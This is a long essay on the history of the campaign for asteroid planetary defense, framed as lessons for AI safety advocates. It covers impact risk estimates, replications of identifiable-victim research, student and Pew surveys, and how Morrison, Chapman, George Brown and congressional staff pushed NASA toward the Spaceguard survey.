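# The campaign to defend Earth from asteroids, and what it can teach AI safety advocates

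## The asteroid hazard and the campaign in outline

Planetary defense is the work of finding and tracking asteroids and comets that could hit Earth and, if necessary, pushing one off course. The field is young, and as late as 2009 NASA, the US space agency, spent less than $4 million a year on the search. By 2022 it was spending about $150 million a year on planetary defense as a whole, according to The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022), a review of NASA's official history. On September 26, 2022, NASA flew its DART spacecraft into a small asteroid to test whether the impact would change the asteroid's path.

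From about 1980, a few dozen scientists pushed for asteroid defense, seeking money to prevent a disaster nobody had ever seen happen. Why they got the money is disputed. The answer also interests people who fear a catastrophe from artificial intelligence, because they too want governments to act before the disaster.

### Sizes, rates and effects

A near-Earth object, or NEO, is an asteroid or comet whose path brings it within 1.3 times Earth's distance from the Sun. That means it comes within about 50 million km of Earth's orbit, according to Landis, Johnson and Fast in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*. The definition is broad, and most NEOs will never come anywhere near Earth. In *Planetary Defence*, Byers and Boley (2023) suspect that this broad definition encourages excited reporting. They cite an asteroid that made headlines in April 2020 although it was due to pass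 6.3 million km away, about 16 times the distance to the Moon.

Comets from the outer solar system are a separate problem, because telescopes can't be relied on to give more than about a year's warning of one. Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993), in *The Impact Hazard*, estimated that these comets made up about a quarter of the total risk. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) put their share at around 1 percent or less.

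The harm an object does depends mostly on its energy, which rises steeply with size because a rock ten times as wide has a thousand times the mass. At a typical 20 km per second, a 10-meter rock carries the energy of about 100 kilotons of TNT, or several Hiroshima bombs. A 100-meter rock carries about 100 megatons, as much as the largest hydrogen bombs. These figures come from *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts*, a chapter of the report that a NASA committee led by the astronomer David Morrison wrote in 1992 at Congress's request. The committee proposed a telescope survey for large NEOs and called it Spaceguard, after a project in an Arthur C. Clarke novel.

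Most stony asteroids tens of meters across break up in the atmosphere before they reach the ground, and the damage comes from the shock wave. The object that burst over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 was about 19 meters wide, and one that size arrives every few decades, according to Byers and Boley. The object that burst over the Tunguska region of Siberia in 1908 knocked down about 2,000 square kilometers of forest and left no crater. Its size is uncertain. Morrison's committee guessed 60 meters, while the National Academies committee cited preliminary work pointing to 30 to 50 meters. Smaller objects are more common, so if the lower range is right, such blasts happen more often, about once every three centuries. For comparison, the asteroid 2024 YR4, which the Webb space telescope imaged in March 2025, is about 60 meters wide, according to *How we track near Earth asteroids* (Hyman,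 2025).

An object of 140 meters or more can devastate a region, and Byers and Boley expect one to hit about every 30,000 years. They expect a 1 km object about once in 500,000 years. It could directly destroy an area as large as a country, and it may also kill people outside that area. A big enough impact throws very fine dust into the stratosphere, where it lingers and dims the Sun. Morrison and his co-authors warned that a temperature drop of a few degrees over many months is enough to ruin harvests, and few countries store a year's food. People would starve even on continents the blast never reached. Objects of 10 km, the size that killed off the dinosaurs, hit perhaps once in 100 million years.

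Estimates of how often asteroids hit Earth have changed over the years. Morrison's committee estimated that 150-meter objects arrive every 5,000 years, six times as often as Byers and Boley estimate for objects of nearly the same size. It gave the 500,000-year interval for an object closer to 2 km across than 1 km. Nobody has observed enough impacts to measure the rates directly, so researchers estimate them from craters on the Moon and the number of asteroids that telescopes find.

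### From speculation to a crater

Two centuries ago, many people doubted that anything orbiting the Sun could strike Earth. *Risk to civilization*, a short account from the planetary scientists' side, traces the change in view to the Mariner and Voyager missions, which showed how much impacts had shaped other worlds. But craters on Mercury did not show that an impact had ever killed anything on Earth.

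On June 6, 1980, the journal *Science* published the argument that changed this. *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction* (Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues, 1980) examined the thin layer of clay that separates the rocks of the Cretaceous, the dinosaurs' last period, from those above. (The two Alvarezes were father and son, a physicist and a geologist.) The clay held far more iridium than expected. The metal is about ten thousand times scarcer in Earth's crust than in meteorites, as the elder Alvarez wrote in *Mass extinctions caused by large bolide impacts*, so something from space must have brought it. Because the layer was so widespread, the object's remains must have drifted around the globe. The team proposed that an asteroid had hit Earth and thrown up dust, which darkened the sky, caused living things to die in huge numbers, and then settled as clay.

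This was an inference from chemistry, and no known crater supported it. According to AirVectors, an enthusiast's history site to be treated with some care, an amateur astronomer named Penfield had already matched two arcs on survey maps of Mexico's Yucatán and found that they made a circle 180 km wide, centered on the village of Puerto Chicxulub. He and Antonio Camargo, of the Mexican oil company Pemex, presented the finding at a geology conference in 1981. The audience was small because most geologists had gone to a workshop on impacts instead. The crater won recognition only about a decade after the Alvarez paper. It is roughly 200 km across, and its age matches that of the extinction. Scientists have since moved the date of the extinction from 65 to 66 million years ago (Astronomy, *June 6, 1980*, 2025).

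Experts were already studying the asteroid hazard, on the evidence of the clay, well before the Chicxulub crater was widely known. According to the 1992 report's *Introduction*, NASA held a workshop on the hazard at Snowmass, Colorado, on July 13–16, 1981, a year after the Alvarez paper. The proceedings were never published, but Morrison and his co-authors wrote in 1993 that the workshop's impact rates did not differ greatly from their own. This timing fits poorly with the National Academies committee's view that the crater's discovery most likely sparked the interest in defending Earth. The discovery did answer the objection that the impact might never have happened.

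### Where 1 in 20,000 comes from

The campaigners feared asteroids about a mile wide, and did not ask for money to stop one as large as the dinosaur killer. In *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, the planetary scientist Chapman (1998) called an impact of that size "nothing to worry about" because it had a one-in-a-million chance of happening in the coming century.

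Morrison's committee counted an impact as a global catastrophe if it destroyed most of the world's crops for a year, killed more than a quarter of humanity, brought on something like a nuclear winter, or threatened the future of modern civilization. The committee thought the smallest object that could cause one was between 0.5 and 5 km across, perhaps near 2 km, and used one such impact every 500,000 years as its working figure.

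1. The chance of the impact in any one year is 1 in 500,000.
2. The impact kills a quarter of humanity, so a given person's chance of dying in it is 1 in 4.
3. Multiplying the two gives that person a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of dying this way each year.
4. Morrison and his co-authors took the death toll to be 1.5 billion. Dividing 1.5 billion by 500,000 years gives 3,000 expected deaths a year.
5. Over a life of 70 years, 70 chances of 1 in 2,000,000 add up to about 1 in 29,000.

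The published figure is 1 in 20,000. Part of the gap arises because the 1993 estimate includes perhaps hundreds of deaths a year from tsunamis caused by impacts in deep ocean. The rest is rounding, since 3,500 deaths a year among the 5.5 billion people then alive gives odds of about 1 in 21,000 over a 75-year life.

Chapman showed the House a table comparing Americans' chances of dying from different causes. An asteroid impact was as likely to kill them as a passenger plane crash, much less likely than electrocution (1 in 5,000), and slightly more likely than a flood (1 in 30,000). The comparison with plane crashes had already appeared in newspapers, including at the start of Ball's *Beware bolts from the blue* in the *Independent*.

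The table omits the error bars. Morrison and colleagues put the risk anywhere from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000, because nobody knows how big an impact has to be before harvests fail worldwide. The quarter of humanity in step 2 is the scientists' definition of a catastrophe, not a model's result. They chose that threshold and then estimated how often a big enough object hits Earth. That is a reasonable way to handle ignorance, but it means the asteroid figure isn't the same kind of number as the airplane figure, which comes from counting actual deaths.

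Later estimates were lower. In *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, Chapman (1999) estimated hundreds of deaths a year, and in 2010 the National Academies committee estimated slightly under 100. By then astronomers had found most of the large objects, and none of those was on course to hit Earth within a century.

### What "no living victims" means

Three thousand expected deaths a year is a long-run average. In almost every year the number is zero, and in a rare year it is 1.5 billion. Morrison's committee itself stressed how artificial the annual figure is. It counts statistical victims, people whom the hazard will harm on average but whom nobody can name.

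Nearly all of these expected deaths would come from a global catastrophe, a kind of event no one has lived through. In the 1993 estimate, blasts like Tunguska's account for only tens of deaths a year, 1 or 2 percent of the total. The committee roughly estimated that such a blast strikes an American city once in a million years, half as often as a global catastrophe occurs.

Smaller impacts have hurt people. Chelyabinsk sent more than 1,000 people to hospital, most of them injured by shattering windows after they rushed over to look at the flash. Tunguska may have killed a few people, though Morrison's committee knew of no fully documented death from any impact. But the campaigners were warning about larger impacts, and Chelyabinsk came 15 years after NASA adopted the 1-kilometer goal, which was to find 90% of NEOs at least that wide within ten years. "No living victims" means that nobody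 alive has survived a kilometer-scale impact or mourns someone killed by one, and that none appears in recorded history. One could conceivably have struck before people kept records without anyone knowing today, because, as the committee pointed out, it would have been too small to leave evidence of a mass extinction in the fossil record.

### Timeline

The main dates from 1980 to 2026, with one still ahead:

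| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 1980 | *Science* publishes the impact explanation of the dinosaurs' extinction | Alvarez and colleagues |
| July 1981 | NASA holds the Snowmass workshop on the impact hazard | *Introduction* |
| 1989 | Chapman and Morrison publish *Cosmic Catastrophes*; Morrison addresses the Congressional Space Caucus | Chapman |
| About 1990 | Geologists recognize the Chicxulub crater | Astronomy |
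| 1992 | Morrison's committee proposes the Spaceguard Survey | Chapman |
| July 1994 | Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hits Jupiter | Landis and colleagues |
| June 1995 | A second NASA committee, under Eugene Shoemaker, publishes a revised survey plan | Chapman |
| March 1998 | Astronomers announce, and a day later withdraw, a possible impact in 2028 by asteroid 1997 XF11; two impact films follow | Chapman |
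| 1998 | NASA takes up the 1-kilometer goal | Landis and colleagues |
| December 2004 | Astronomers briefly give the asteroid Apophis a real chance of hitting Earth in 2029 | National Academies |
| 2005 | Congress sets the 140-meter goal: 90% of NEOs at least that wide by 2020 | Landis and colleagues |
| End of 2010 | NASA reaches the 1-kilometer goal | Landis and colleagues |
| 2013 | An asteroid bursts over Chelyabinsk | Byers and Boley |
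| January 2016 | NASA opens its Planetary Defense Coordination Office | Landis and colleagues |
| September 2022 | DART hits the asteroid Dimorphos | The Space Review |
| March 2025 | The Webb telescope images asteroid 2024 YR4 | Hyman |
| 2027 (planned) | NASA launches NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope for the 140-meter goal | Landis and colleagues |

### Four explanations

One explanation of how the campaign got its program is expert work inside government. Morrison briefed members of Congress, Congress asked NASA for studies, and committees of astronomers wrote them. Another is the effect of events and films. Chapman wrote in 1999 that the public had once been wholly unaware of the hazard and that the false alarm and the two films of 1998 had done most to change that. A less friendly explanation is self-interest. Chapman raised this too, citing doubts about the sudden interest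 that Cold War weapons experts had taken in asteroids. A further explanation is the low price. The astronomers Sagan and Ostro, writing in the 1990s, thought the hazard well worth a closer look, especially because "it is so cheap" next to much else that civilization does.

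## Whether a campaign needs victims

Nobody can name the people an asteroid will kill, and most of them probably haven't been born. Informed people disagree about how much this hurts a campaign. Some think people give money and political support to victims they can picture, so astronomers, who could offer only a long-run average of deaths, started with a severe disadvantage. Others think a dreadful enough danger can move people without any victims if credible experts confirm it is real and can offer a remedy. The experimental evidence for such a disadvantage looked strong until about ten years ago but looks much weaker now.

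### The girl and the sales tax

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between identified and statistical lives in a 1968 essay on the value of saving a life. He imagined a six-year-old girl who needs a costly operation to live until Christmas, and he expected strangers to flood her with small donations. Then he imagined that Massachusetts fails to pass a sales tax, its hospitals get worse, and preventable deaths rise slightly. He thought hardly anyone would cry over those deaths or write a check to prevent them.

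This observation is hard to test because a girl in the news differs from a statistic in many ways. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, discussed four possible causes of the effect. One is the proportion of a group that is at risk. Ten deaths in a village of 200 trouble people more than ten deaths in a country of many millions. A child stuck in a well is a group of one, so rescuing her saves the whole group.

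Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, compared identified with unidentified victims while removing nearly every other difference between them. In their laboratory game, some participants lost their money, and those who kept theirs could give part of it to a loser they knew only by a number. They gave more if the experimenters had already determined the number than if they were about to. A field experiment with donations to Habitat for Humanity, which builds houses for needy families, had the same result. People gave more when they read that the family "has been selected" than when they read that it "will be selected", although they never learned which family it was. If that result is sound, future asteroid victims are in about the worst position possible to attract help, because nobody can yet determine who they will be.

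The best-known experiment came next, in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). An experimenter approached 121 people sitting alone in a student center in Pennsylvania and paid each of them $5 to fill in a survey. Each person also got an envelope and a letter about hunger in Africa, and could privately give any of the $5 to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and short description of one little girl, and others had facts and figures about the food crisis. People whose letter described the girl gave $2.83 on average, compared with $1.17 for those who got the facts and figures.

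Half of the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific sufferers than to statistics. Among them, the average gift for the girl fell to $1.36, while the gift for the statistical victims hardly changed, at $1.26. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use arguments to make the public care about unnamed people.

The experiment did not fully support sympathy as the explanation, because people who read about the girl did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the figures. The evidence for sympathy was that feelings correlated more strongly with gifts among those who read about the girl (0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39 in the other three groups).

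The idea kept spreading despite such doubts. The 2014 paper *Compassion Fade* said that numerous studies had shown the effect and that it was "quite evident outside the laboratory". A Big Think essay, written before asteroid deflection was in the budget, attributed the lack of funding partly to human psychology, because people don't get very worked up about threats of this sort.

### What the replications left standing

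In 2016 Lee and Feeley pooled 41 results from 22 experiments on the identifiable victim effect and found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and getting help for that victim. That accounts for 0.25% of the variation in how much people help. The effect was reliable mainly in narrow conditions, such as a request for money for a single photographed child who lives in poverty and bears little blame for it. The three studies with the most statistical power found almost no effect, and in one of them, with 12,802 participants, the correlation was 0.004.

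When small studies find an effect and large ones don't, a common reason is that small studies that found no effect went unpublished. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalyzed the pooled studies and found moderate evidence of this bias. After correcting for it, they estimated the correlation at 0.002. They calculated that the data were about 15 times as likely if the effect did not exist as if it did.

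They also repeated the Save the Children experiment in a modified form. In the original, whether people read about the girl or the statistics accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in gifts. In the repeat it accounted for none, with a margin of error reaching only 0.3 percent, according to the entry on *Sympathy and callousness* in FORRT's public atlas of replications.

The original study may have found such a large gap because its two letters differed in much more than the number of victims, as Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) point out in *The elusive power of the individual victim*. The girl's letter had a picture and a story, and it explained how the money would help her. The other letter had bullet points, no picture and no such explanation, and some of the people it described were adults.

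Hart and colleagues ran two experiments, with 924 and 1,085 Americans, to remove these differences. In the larger one, they paired each text with no image, a picture of a person, or a map, to separate the effect of the picture from that of the story. In the other, they wrote appeals for one poor single mother, for five, for millions, or for one among millions. They measured people's feelings, their willingness to donate or volunteer, and their support for bills in Congress to help such women. They found no significant difference between the individual and the group in either experiment.

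Some of the evidence is positive. *Helping one or helping many?* pooled studies of 13,259 people and concluded that larger groups of victims attract less help than smaller ones. This finding concerns the number of victims, so it could apply to a campaign even if every victim were named. There is also evidence against it. An influential experiment by Kogut and Ritov had found that people would give more for one identified sick child than for eight, but a close replication with 1,835 Americans found that neither the number of children nor their identification made a difference.

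Presenting a particular victim has affected people's feelings more reliably than their donations. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* found that people felt more emotion when they saw or read about a particular child, but they weren't willing to give more, and in one experiment they were willing to give less.

So the general claim, that people reliably do more for an identified person than for statistical victims, has mostly not held up. A charity may still raise slightly more with a photograph of one poor child than with a table of statistics. But the asteroid campaigners wanted a government program, not donations, and some older research on public policy found the opposite effect. Hart and colleagues recount that the political scientist Iyengar found more support for welfare programs among people who had seen statistics on poverty than among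 people who had seen one poor person's story. Hart had also found that readers were more willing to support climate policy after a news story about many polar bears than after one about a single bear. One explanation is that a story about one person makes the audience more likely to blame that person for the problem.

### Dread without a date

The opposing view comes from research on how people judge risks. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who worked on the Save the Children experiment, was a leading figure in this field and co-wrote the 1993 paper on the impact hazard. In that paper, Morrison and colleagues explain that technical experts rate a danger largely by the deaths they expect from it. Laypeople also consider how much they dread it, whether anyone can control it, how many people it could kill at once and whether it threatens future generations. This is why people fear nuclear power more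 than medical X-rays, though both involve radiation. Trust matters too, since people trust doctors more than they trust industry.

Asteroids have nearly every feature on that list. *Risk to civilization* made this point early on, and noted with some puzzlement that people had nevertheless hardly discussed the danger. This is a problem for the theory. A hazard can have every dreadful quality and still frighten nobody if people haven't heard of it or don't believe it concerns them.

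People do get frightened when somebody gives a date for an impact. Chapman (2003), in *How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society*, mentions a brief panic in China in December 1989, which observers blamed on a mistaken television report. He says the false alarm over asteroid 1997 XF11 also scared some people, including schoolchildren. Yet he reports that most people in the world had still never heard of the hazard, and that it still seemed like fiction to those who had. Both the panic and the indifference fit the 1993 expectation that a credible prediction of a particular impact would terrify people, while a statistical threat might not.

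Friedman (2014) argues instead that what people want from government mostly reflects which victims they think deserve protection and whether they think the matter is government's business. He surveyed 3,000 Americans, asking them to compare 100 life-threatening risks in pairs. Their judgments of which risks kill more people had a correlation of 0.82 with actual deaths, but explained relatively little of what they wanted the government to do. Asteroid defense should do well by both of Friedman's standards, since nobody brings an impact on himself and no private citizen can prevent one. This extrapolates from his argument, but it would explain why people who had never worried about asteroids could accept a program to defend against them.

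### Two hundred students in Oregon

Slovic and a colleague, Peterson, ran the first survey of opinion on impacts shortly after *Newsweek* put the subject on its cover in November 1992. They questioned 200 University of Oregon students with a median age of 20. Only about 25% had heard of the hazard before. Each student read a seven-page briefing of press articles about it, then rated 24 hazards on 11 scales and agreed or disagreed with a list of statements about asteroids.

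The students ranked asteroid impact 14th of the 24 hazards in risk to the American public, above floods, air travel, prescription drugs, medical X-rays and bacteria in food, and below earthquakes and hurricanes. They gave it extreme ratings for being catastrophic, uncontrollable, poorly understood and far off in time.

Only 6% expected a catastrophic impact within 50 years, while 35% thought the next one was more than 1,000 years away. About a third (34%) denied that a threatening asteroid could appear within the next 20 years. The researchers also showed the students a statement that scientists expect a civilization-threatening impact every 300,000 to 1,000,000 years, and asked what it meant:

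- 56% felt that people need not really worry about the threat in their own lifetimes.
- 38% agreed that no such asteroid would appear for thousands of years.
- 33% found the statement unbelievable because nobody can predict the future that far ahead.

Morrison and colleagues took the answers as signs of confusion, and added that many scientists also mistake a long average interval for a long wait. But the students were close to right. At the stated rate, the chance of an impact in any 50 years is between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 20,000, so the 94% who did not expect one were right. Whether such odds are worth worrying about is a matter of judgment. The 38% were very probably right too, but they could not have known it, because astronomers had then found fewer than a tenth of the 1-kilometer asteroids and one of the others could have been heading for Earth.

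The students gave modest support to searching for asteroids. They strongly preferred to collect more data before anyone built a defense, and many opposed putting weapons in space even to deflect an incoming asteroid. Support for tracking and defense was highest among students who trusted both scientists and the government, and lowest among those who worried about the militarization of space or thought the next big impact was very far off.

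The survey can't show what Americans thought in 1992. The sample was small, young and from one university, as Morrison and colleagues warn. A bigger problem is that three-quarters of the students had no opinion on asteroids until the researchers gave them articles to read. Their answers show how young people react to seven pages of press coverage, which is still useful because the campaigners hoped to inform the public in much the same way. Morrison and colleagues were pleasantly surprised that the students found the scientists so credible, but the articles were mostly favorable to those scientists.

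### The 1993 predictions, scored

Morrison and colleagues listed reasons to expect public apathy and reasons to expect concern. They wrote without hindsight, before NASA had a survey goal and before Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter.

| What they expected | What followed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Apathy:** nature seems benign, and people usually act only after living through a disaster | NASA took up the 1-kilometer goal in 1998 and Congress set the 140-meter goal in 2005, both before Chelyabinsk | Wrong about the goals |
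| **Apathy:** low odds weigh more with people than terrible consequences | NASA was still spending under $4 million a year on the search in 2009 | Right for over 15 years |
| **Apathy:** people barely feel the difference between one large death toll and another | The campaign offers no clean test | Can't be scored |
| **Apathy:** people undervalue protection that isn't complete | The search went ahead although it can't give long warning of comets | No sign of it |
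| **Concern:** the dinosaurs' fate shows the danger is real, and credible scientists vouch for it | Congress asked NASA for studies, and astronomers wrote them | Right about Congress |
| **Concern:** a large impact would be worse than any other natural disaster | NASA's first goal covered the objects big enough to threaten civilization | Fits |
| **Concern:** the government already spends money on less likely deaths | It spent money on this too, but very little for many years | Right in principle |
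| **Concern:** people dread what they can't control | Short scares, while most people stayed unaware | Mostly wrong |

They also predicted that the press would report more near misses and that public awareness would grow. Chapman's *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) describes widespread media attention, especially from the spring of 1997, but minimal funding and no serious interest from FEMA, the US disaster agency, or from specialists in natural hazards. A NASA official in charge of space science had deliberately played the subject down.

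The 1993 list, which focused on the public, had left out this kind of apathy. An official who sympathizes with statistical victims may still ignore asteroids because he has other things to pay for. Chapman himself thought many other hazards deserved more urgent attention.

### Approval is cheap

Asteroid monitoring was popular by the time good national polls existed. In 2018, the Pew Research Center asked 2,541 American adults how NASA should rank its tasks, and 62% called monitoring asteroids and other objects that could hit Earth a top priority. Monitoring the climate got 63%, sending astronauts to Mars 18%, and sending them back to the Moon 13%. When Pew repeated the poll in 2023 with 10,329 adults, asteroids came first with 60%, ahead of climate at 50%, the Moon at 12% and Mars at 11%. NASA had flown DART into an asteroid between the two polls, but the share who called asteroid monitoring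 a top priority had not grown.

When asked directly, most Americans rank asteroid monitoring above the most famous things NASA does, which suggests that the public can care about a danger without victims. But the polls don't show that public support created the program. The earlier poll was taken 20 years after NASA adopted the 1-kilometer goal, and people may approve of asteroid monitoring partly because it already exists and seems sensible.

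NASA's spending did not follow the ranking either. Planetary defense received roughly $150 million in 2022, well under 1% of the agency's budget of about $24 billion, and the unpopular Moon program cost many times more.

Pew's respondents could call something a top priority without agreeing to give up another program, pay a higher tax, write to Congress or change their vote. Slovic and Peterson's students didn't have to pay for the detection they supported either. People may agree to help but commit little, even when the money is hypothetical. When Hart and colleagues asked people what they would do with a possible $50 prize, 68% were willing to give some of it to the poor mothers, but the average pledge was about $13. The surveys suggest that the public approved of what the campaigners wanted. They are not evidence that many people would have gone to any trouble to get an asteroid program,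 or punished a politician for refusing one.

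## The view that scientists and a few members of Congress brought it about

If few voters would have gone to any trouble for an asteroid program, the push for one must have come from someone else. One explanation is that it came from a small group of scientists, who worked out how big the danger was and explained it to congressional staff. A House committee then told NASA to study it. The best evidence for this explanation is that the committee gave its order in September 1990, almost four years before Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and more than seven years before the two impact films came out.

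### From a retreat to a committee's order

In June 1980, the same month that *Science* published the Alvarez paper, a panel at a retreat of the NASA Advisory Council suggested investigating the danger from asteroids and comets. The council, a group of senior outsiders, was meeting on Martha's Vineyard to look for themes for future programs. The panel included Barney Oliver, a vice-president of Hewlett-Packard. Chapman, who took part in much of what followed, knows of no evidence that the Alvarezes' work prompted the NASA effort.

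According to a newspaper report from the time, *Asteroid collision threat to Earth*, the council urged the government to start a "project spacewatch" that would track asteroids and, if necessary, send out spacecraft armed with hydrogen bombs. The council also feared that people might mistake an impact for a surprise attack and start a nuclear war.

The workshop at Snowmass came a year after the retreat. Eugene Shoemaker, a geologist who had shown that Meteor Crater in Arizona was an impact crater, chaired a group of astronomers, geologists, engineers and military experts. Chapman belonged to a smaller group that calculated the risk in a form people could compare with other natural hazards. He and Morrison later based their own estimates on its work. The participants also discussed how to find asteroids and how to destroy one with nuclear explosives.

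They wrote a 90-page draft report, but NASA never released it. One participant, George Wetherill, worried that calling for nuclear weapons in space would make the Cold War more dangerous. Such disagreements caused some delay. Some people later suspected that NASA had held the report back because it was controversial. Chapman interviewed Shoemaker, several participants and the NASA official responsible, and concluded that Shoemaker had taken on too much work and never finished the report.

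For most of the 1980s, the scientists had an estimate of the danger and did very little with it in Washington. Even other scientists were reluctant to discuss it. In 1988 the organizers of a conference on mass extinctions rejected a paper by Chapman and Morrison on the present-day hazard, partly because they feared it would distort the discussion of past extinctions. After an appeal, they let the two men put up a poster.

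Chapman and Morrison summarized the Snowmass conclusions in the last chapter of *Cosmic Catastrophes*, their 1989 book for general readers. The book got modest national coverage, and the House's Space Caucus invited Morrison to speak. On June 26, 1989, he met about 25 congressional staffers. One was Terry Dawson, who worked on the House science committee for George Brown, a California Democrat.

The next push came from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), the professional society of aerospace engineers. In April 1990 it published a position paper, *Dealing with the Threat of an Asteroid Striking the Earth*. The AIAA recommended a "systematic and open program" to find asteroids that cross Earth's orbit, and a study of ways to deflect or destroy one. It noted that astronomers were finding only 10 to 20 such asteroids a year, although more than 1,000 at least half a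 mile wide were probably still undiscovered. Additional telescopes would cost $2–3 million each.

The engineers also wrote that the average person's risk from an impact was comparable to that of an airplane trip, citing Morrison's talk to the House. Most of the story comes from Chapman and Morrison, who had reason to remember their own part as important. (Chapman calls his chapter of the book "a critical influence".) The engineers' footnote is useful evidence because they had no such reason and were writing within a year of the talk.

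The AIAA lobbied the House science committee. At Brown's request, Dawson drafted language to accompany a NASA authorization bill, and it appeared on September 26, 1990. The committee considered it "imperative" that astronomers find asteroids much faster. It directed NASA to hold two workshop studies within a year of the bill's passage. One would plan a detection program, including its costs, schedule and equipment, and the other would examine ways of altering an asteroid's orbit or destroying it. These were nearly the same as the engineers' two recommendations. Like the engineers and Morrison, the committee reasoned that an impact was extremely unlikely but would have such large consequences that it was prudent to assess the threat.

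The campaign did get help from one event. On March 23, 1989, an asteroid called 1989FC, later named Asclepius, crossed Earth's orbit at a point where Earth had been six hours before. Astronomers noticed it only after it had passed. NASA issued a press release calling this a near miss, which made headlines around the world. The AIAA's engineers opened their paper with the event, and NASA later described the paper as a response to it. But calling it a near miss was mostly an exaggeration. Chapman points out that the asteroid's orbit doesn't exactly intersect Earth's and that many asteroids pass much closer without anyone noticing. The event gave the engineers an occasion to write, but their argument came from Morrison and his colleagues.

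### Why the astronomers asked for telescopes first

NASA chose Morrison to lead the detection study. Its 24 members, from four continents, met three times in 1991 and finished their report, *The Spaceguard Survey*, the following January. The report proposed a network of six telescopes with mirrors 2.5 meters across, some in each hemisphere. It would cost about $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, and the group hoped other countries would pay perhaps half. Within about 25 years, the network would find more than 90% of the potentially threatening asteroids over 1 km wide. NASA expected a nearly complete census to take several centuries at the rate astronomers were then finding these asteroids.

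The committee derived the size of the telescopes from the orbits of the asteroids:

1. A near-Earth object passes fairly close to Earth only once every few years. To catch nearly all of them in a decade or two, astronomers have to watch space out to the inner edge of the main asteroid belt, about 200 million km away.
2. At that distance, an asteroid 1 km wide that reflects only 3% of the sunlight falling on it has a brightness of magnitude 22. That is about 2.5 million times fainter than the faintest star most people can see without a telescope.
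3. Detecting something that faint takes a mirror about 2 meters across.

Astronomers could tell asteroids from stars because asteroids move. They could do this with ordinary telescopes on the ground, and Spacewatch, a small telescope at the University of Arizona, had already shown that computers could automate the search.

The committee did not ask for a defense. An asteroid that was going to hit Earth would typically make hundreds of moderately close passes first, so a thorough survey would probably find it decades ahead, which would be enough time to design a defense against that particular asteroid. NASA called the chance of discovering such an asteroid less than a few years before impact "vanishingly small". Without a survey, engineers would have to prepare for an object of unknown size, composition and arrival date that would most likely never come.

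The committee also claimed that the survey could cut the risk by up to 75%. A survey could do this without moving any asteroids because the risk was largely a matter of not knowing which ones would hit. If astronomers tracked the objects responsible for three-quarters of the danger and found that none would hit in the next century, people would only have to worry about the rest. If one of them was on its way, astronomers would have found it early enough for a spacecraft to push it aside. The committee acknowledged that the argument is weaker for comets from the outer solar system, because they arrive with so little warning.

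Asking for a survey also made political sense because a telescope can't threaten another country. By contrast, NASA's companion workshop on intercepting asteroids, held at Los Alamos, drew a lot of hostile press to the subject.

### Brown, Dawson and NASA's two refusals

George Brown had a degree in physics and often described himself as a scientist, which was rare in Congress. Morrison (1999), in *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown*, called him Spaceguard's strongest supporter in Congress. Brown chaired the House science committee until Republicans took control of the House in 1995, so he could hold a hearing on a subject even if no voter had asked for one.

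In March 1993 his committee held a hearing on the two studies. Brown told colleagues who were new to the subject that he understood their skepticism. "None of our friends, relatives, or constituents have ever been killed by an asteroid," he said. He argued that Congress nonetheless had a duty to oversee everything that affected citizens' health and welfare, especially where it could push the administration to act.

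Wesley Huntress, NASA's head of space science, answered by telling the committee about the modest searches NASA was already paying for. According to Chapman, Huntress saw the hazard as competing with the basic research he preferred and had no interest in doing more than he had to. NASA had sent Congress short, watered-down versions of the studies, printed few copies and issued no press release. In 1992 it had invited astronomers to apply for what was reportedly $1.5 million in detection money. By the time it awarded the grants in 1993, less than $500,000 was left, and nobody got any of the six telescopes.

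In July 1994, while pieces of the comet were still hitting Jupiter, Brown's committee tried again. It wanted NASA to catalog, within ten years and "to the extent practicable", every comet and asteroid over 1 km wide that crossed Earth's orbit, and it asked for a plan. NASA gave the job to Shoemaker, who was again overcommitted, and his group took nearly a year longer than intended.

Shoemaker's group found a cheaper way to do the survey. Electronic light detectors had improved so much, partly through research sponsored by the Air Force, that fewer and smaller telescopes would be enough. In NASA's *The Near-Earth Objects Survey Workgroup Report*, the group proposed using two telescopes with mirrors about 2 meters across, one of them already under construction, and one or two existing telescopes half that size. It expected these to find 60–70% of the 1-kilometer objects within ten years and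 more than 90% within fifteen. With help from the Air Force and other countries, the survey might reach 90% by 2006.

Accounts of the cost differ. Chapman describes a ten-year program for about $60 million. The group asked for $24 million over the first five years and about $3.5 million a year after that, or $41.5 million over ten years. The fifteen-year total is $59 million, so Chapman's figure may instead cover the time the group needed to reach 90%. The group's figures leave out whatever the Air Force would have spent on its own telescopes.

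The plan was small on either count. NASA was already spending about $1 million a year on searches. The group warned that at this rate astronomers would find only about 25% of the large objects in ten years and wouldn't reach 90% until the middle of the 21st century. In August 1995 NASA quietly sent the plan to Congress and recommended against starting the survey, citing budget pressure.

This time Congress didn't hold a hearing. The Republicans had won the House in the November 1994 election, Brown had lost his chairmanship, and Dawson was gone. Chapman thinks Dawson was pivotal in keeping asteroids before Congress, and lists his departure among the reasons Shoemaker's plan languished. He says the parties did not differ much on the issue, so the problem was mostly that particular people had left or lost their positions.

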